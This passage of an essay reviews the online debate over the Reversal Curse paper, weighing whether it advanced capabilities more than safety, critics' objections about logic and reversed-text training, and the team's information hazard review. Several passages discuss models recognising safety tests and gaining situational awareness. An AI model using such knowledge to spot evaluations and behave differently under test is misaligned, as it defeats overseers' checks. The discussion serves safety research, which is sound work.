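Some LessWrong readers saw the paper as capabilities research rather than safety research. One wrote to Berglund and colleagues that such research could have a huge impact on capabilities and a much smaller, indirect one on safety, and asked why they had done and published it. Another liked to think of the paper as a "capability request" for models that could learn a fact in both directions after seeing it once.

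One of the authors replied to the first reader in a personal capacity. The author wrote that the result shows important differences between human cognition and that of language models, which helps people understand the models' "psychology", and judged that this benefit outweighed the downside of advancing capabilities. The author named no alignment problem that the result would help to solve, so half of the reader's complaint went unanswered.

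The commenter who had proposed training on reversed text made the most developed criticism. He saw two unstated arguments behind the paper. The first is that people learn relations in both directions and models don't, so models have a fundamental flaw. The second is that people do this without training on reversed text, so a model that needs it still has the flaw.

He provisionally accepted the first argument but rejected the second because nobody knows how brains learn. A brain might well practise predicting earlier events from later ones, which would amount to training on reversed text. If reversed text fixed the problem, he thought the paper showed only that models trained in both directions are smarter than models trained in one, and suggested a small change to the training data. In that case he considered it an "obscurely-framed capabilities result", with little particular relevance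 to safety or to understanding how models work internally.

Evans replied by questioning the argument that the critic had accepted. He guessed that people also learn in one direction. They can't easily recite a poem backwards, and someone learning Spanish may repeat "casa, house, casa, house" until they have learned both orders. People may also recall a fact forwards and then rearrange it in working memory. He called all this highly speculative.

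If he is right, the critic has a stronger case. *The Reversal Curse* opens by contrasting the models with a human who learns one fact about Valentina Tereshkova and can immediately answer the reverse question. If people manage this partly by rehearsing facts in both orders, then training a model on both orders is close to what people do, and nobody can call it cheating. The paper's value for alignment would then rest on the difference between in-context and out-of-context reasoning, a difference Evans stressed in his reply to Gao.

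### Whether a harmless flaw matters

The same critic argued that a model's failure to meet an ideal, in this case logic, matters only if it causes practical problems, an objection he called the "Approximator's Counter". If it causes none, he wrote, the finding "may simply disprove the value of that idealized standard".

The researcher and the critic can both accept that falling short of the ideal should cause harm if the ideal is worth having. The researcher believes in the ideal and so concludes that the flaw must matter, while the critic sees no harm and concludes that the ideal isn't worth having. The critic quoted Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that a contradiction found in arithmetic would only prove that an arithmetic containing one could still be very useful.

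The critic thought logic had a poor record. If it worked well, he argued, people would be using Cyc, a long-running project to build intelligence out of hand-written logical rules, instead of language models. He also denied that perfect symmetry would be an improvement, because a model that stored "A is B" and "B is A" identically would lose any difference in what the two statements suggest. Two-way storage may also be harder for a network to learn than it looks, because it has to learn which relations can be reversed.

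On performance, he argued that a model can memorise the answer to any question people really ask, and that a question nobody asks doesn't matter. He allowed for two exceptions. The first was that reversed questions might each be rare but together form a class big enough to limit how good models can get, which he doubted. The second was that models might already have learned the easy material, so that reversal was about to become what held them back. He found this more plausible, and proposed testing it by training models of several sizes on reversed data and comparing how quickly they improve.

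Evans agreed with much of this. He defended logic for formal subjects such as mathematics, but doubted that long chains of deduction would be much use in messier ones. He had also meant to include reasoning from evidence. In his example, a model would have to infer that a coin was biased from the results of many flips, each worded differently and scattered across its training documents, when none of the documents stated this. His team later gave models a biased-coin task in *Connecting the Dots*.

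The critic's dilemma is a strong objection to the paper's presentation but a much weaker one to the question behind it. Berglund and colleagues appeal to logic and to what a good learner would do, which invites readers to ask why a model should meet those standards. Someone worried about safety tests doesn't need to defend these standards. If a model can't infer something dangerous, that is good news, but developers would still want to know why it can't and how long that will last. Memorisation doesn't settle the matter either, because a model may encounter a new safety test for the first time when it matters most. The general framing therefore made the work harder to defend than it needed to be.

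Another reader thought research like this describes current systems well but is unlikely to help predict even the very near future, and argued that anyone who wanted to know about Mary Lee Pfeiffer could use Bing. The reader was right about users, who now routinely have chatbots that search the web. The claim holds up less well for training, since researchers were still finding the effect in small models in 2026.

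### The capability cost

The team had considered the risks of publishing before any of these readers raised them. In the list of contributions, Berglund and colleagues credit Balesni and Evans with contributing to an information hazard review, but do not say what the reviewers examined or concluded. *Taken out of context* lists no such review, although it concerns an ability that its authors call potentially dangerous. Someone may still have carried one out, but the difference suggests that, with the reversal paper, the team worried about helping people build stronger models, not about alarming anyone.

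Evans gave more detail in *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, in answer to a question from Max Kaufmann, one of the paper's co-authors. Before releasing the paper, the team asked someone at a top AI lab how much it would accelerate capabilities, choosing a person outside their own group to reduce bias. Evans did not name the adviser or say what the advice was, but the team did release the paper. An expert at a leading lab is well placed to judge what would help such a lab, but has interests of their own, and one opinion is weak support for a decision that others cannot check.

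The author who called the curse "likely not a big deal in practice" on LessWrong expected the loss in capability to be small as well. Nobody had noticed the problem, but that is weak evidence of a small loss, because a lab can lose performance to a fault it has never looked for. A better reason to expect a small loss is that training data states many facts in both orders, including most of those users ask about.

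The author also argued that if fixing the curse brought large gains, developers could already have switched to models such as BERT, which probably don't have it. But a developer who switched would give up whatever makes next-word models convenient for writing long answers. The critic proposed a much smaller change, keeping the ordinary model and reversing some of its training data. The author's argument shows that the gain wasn't big enough to justify changing the whole design, but reversing data could still bring a modest improvement for very little extra effort.

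Later work on fixing the reversal curse found about that much. Golovneva and colleagues got a small benchmark gain from reversed text, which is useful mainly to a developer who is running out of good text. A later LessWrong comment reported that the gain also held with equal computing power, but the team's benchmark averages do not support this. The experiment used small models of a single size, so it can't show whether the gain grows with scale, which the critic had wanted to know.

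It is doubtful how much of even this small gain should count against the fellows. Two other groups published the effect at about the same time, so anyone trying to improve models could have learned of it without the fellows' paper. The fellows drew more attention to the effect, and an accessible paper spreads its help to capabilities, as well as its benefits, to more people.

A safety framing would not have kept the idea from anyone, because *Taken out of context* had already reported both the effect and a possible remedy. Safety-framed work can also raise the same concern. When the interviewer asked whether people might use the situational-awareness questions to train more capable agents, Evans replied that companies were already teaching models about themselves with far larger datasets. He added that anyone who knows how to increase situational awareness can probably also decrease it.

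In the thread, neither the authors nor their critics discussed a possible drawback of repairing the reversal curse. If one-way learning makes it harder for a model to recognise a new safety test, then a repair removes that protection. This could matter even if the repair barely improves results on ordinary benchmarks, because a model that connects facts in both directions may also be better at connecting a test question with a paper it once read. None of the repair studies described earlier measured this. A safety researcher could test it using the chatbots from *Taken out of context* and a model trained on reversed text.

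### Where the sides part

Much of the argument about dilution depends on whether research must be done for the sake of alignment to count as alignment work. Wang and Sun study whether a model has a single representation of each concept because they want models to generalise better. The same question matters to anyone who wants to read a model's beliefs or remove a dangerous fact from it. If only the topic matters, their paper is evidence that the general framing worked. Someone who thinks the motive also matters will call it dilution, and can fairly point out that people who want better models will stop once the models are better, whether or not anyone has asked how the change affects safety tests.

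Evans and his critics also disagree about whether researchers can understand models better without making them more capable. He expects most of the knowledge that helps people control models to make the models more useful too, so he doesn't think a result is suspect just because a developer can use it. He adds that companies can make models stronger without understanding them, by making them bigger, but can't gain control over them that way. The critics want to see a particular safety benefit before they accept the added capability. In the reversal curse paper, the authors offered a better general understanding and a list of related questions, but did not name a safety measure that anyone should change.

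The last disagreement is about whether a limitation is worth studying if it will soon disappear. Gao thinks it is, because some alignment method may be relying on it without anyone having noticed. The reader who recommended Bing thinks facts about today's failures go out of date before anyone can use them. An example of such a method would do more to settle this than further argument. The obvious place to look is among methods that train a model to forget something, which can be tested by asking for the forgotten fact in the opposite direction.
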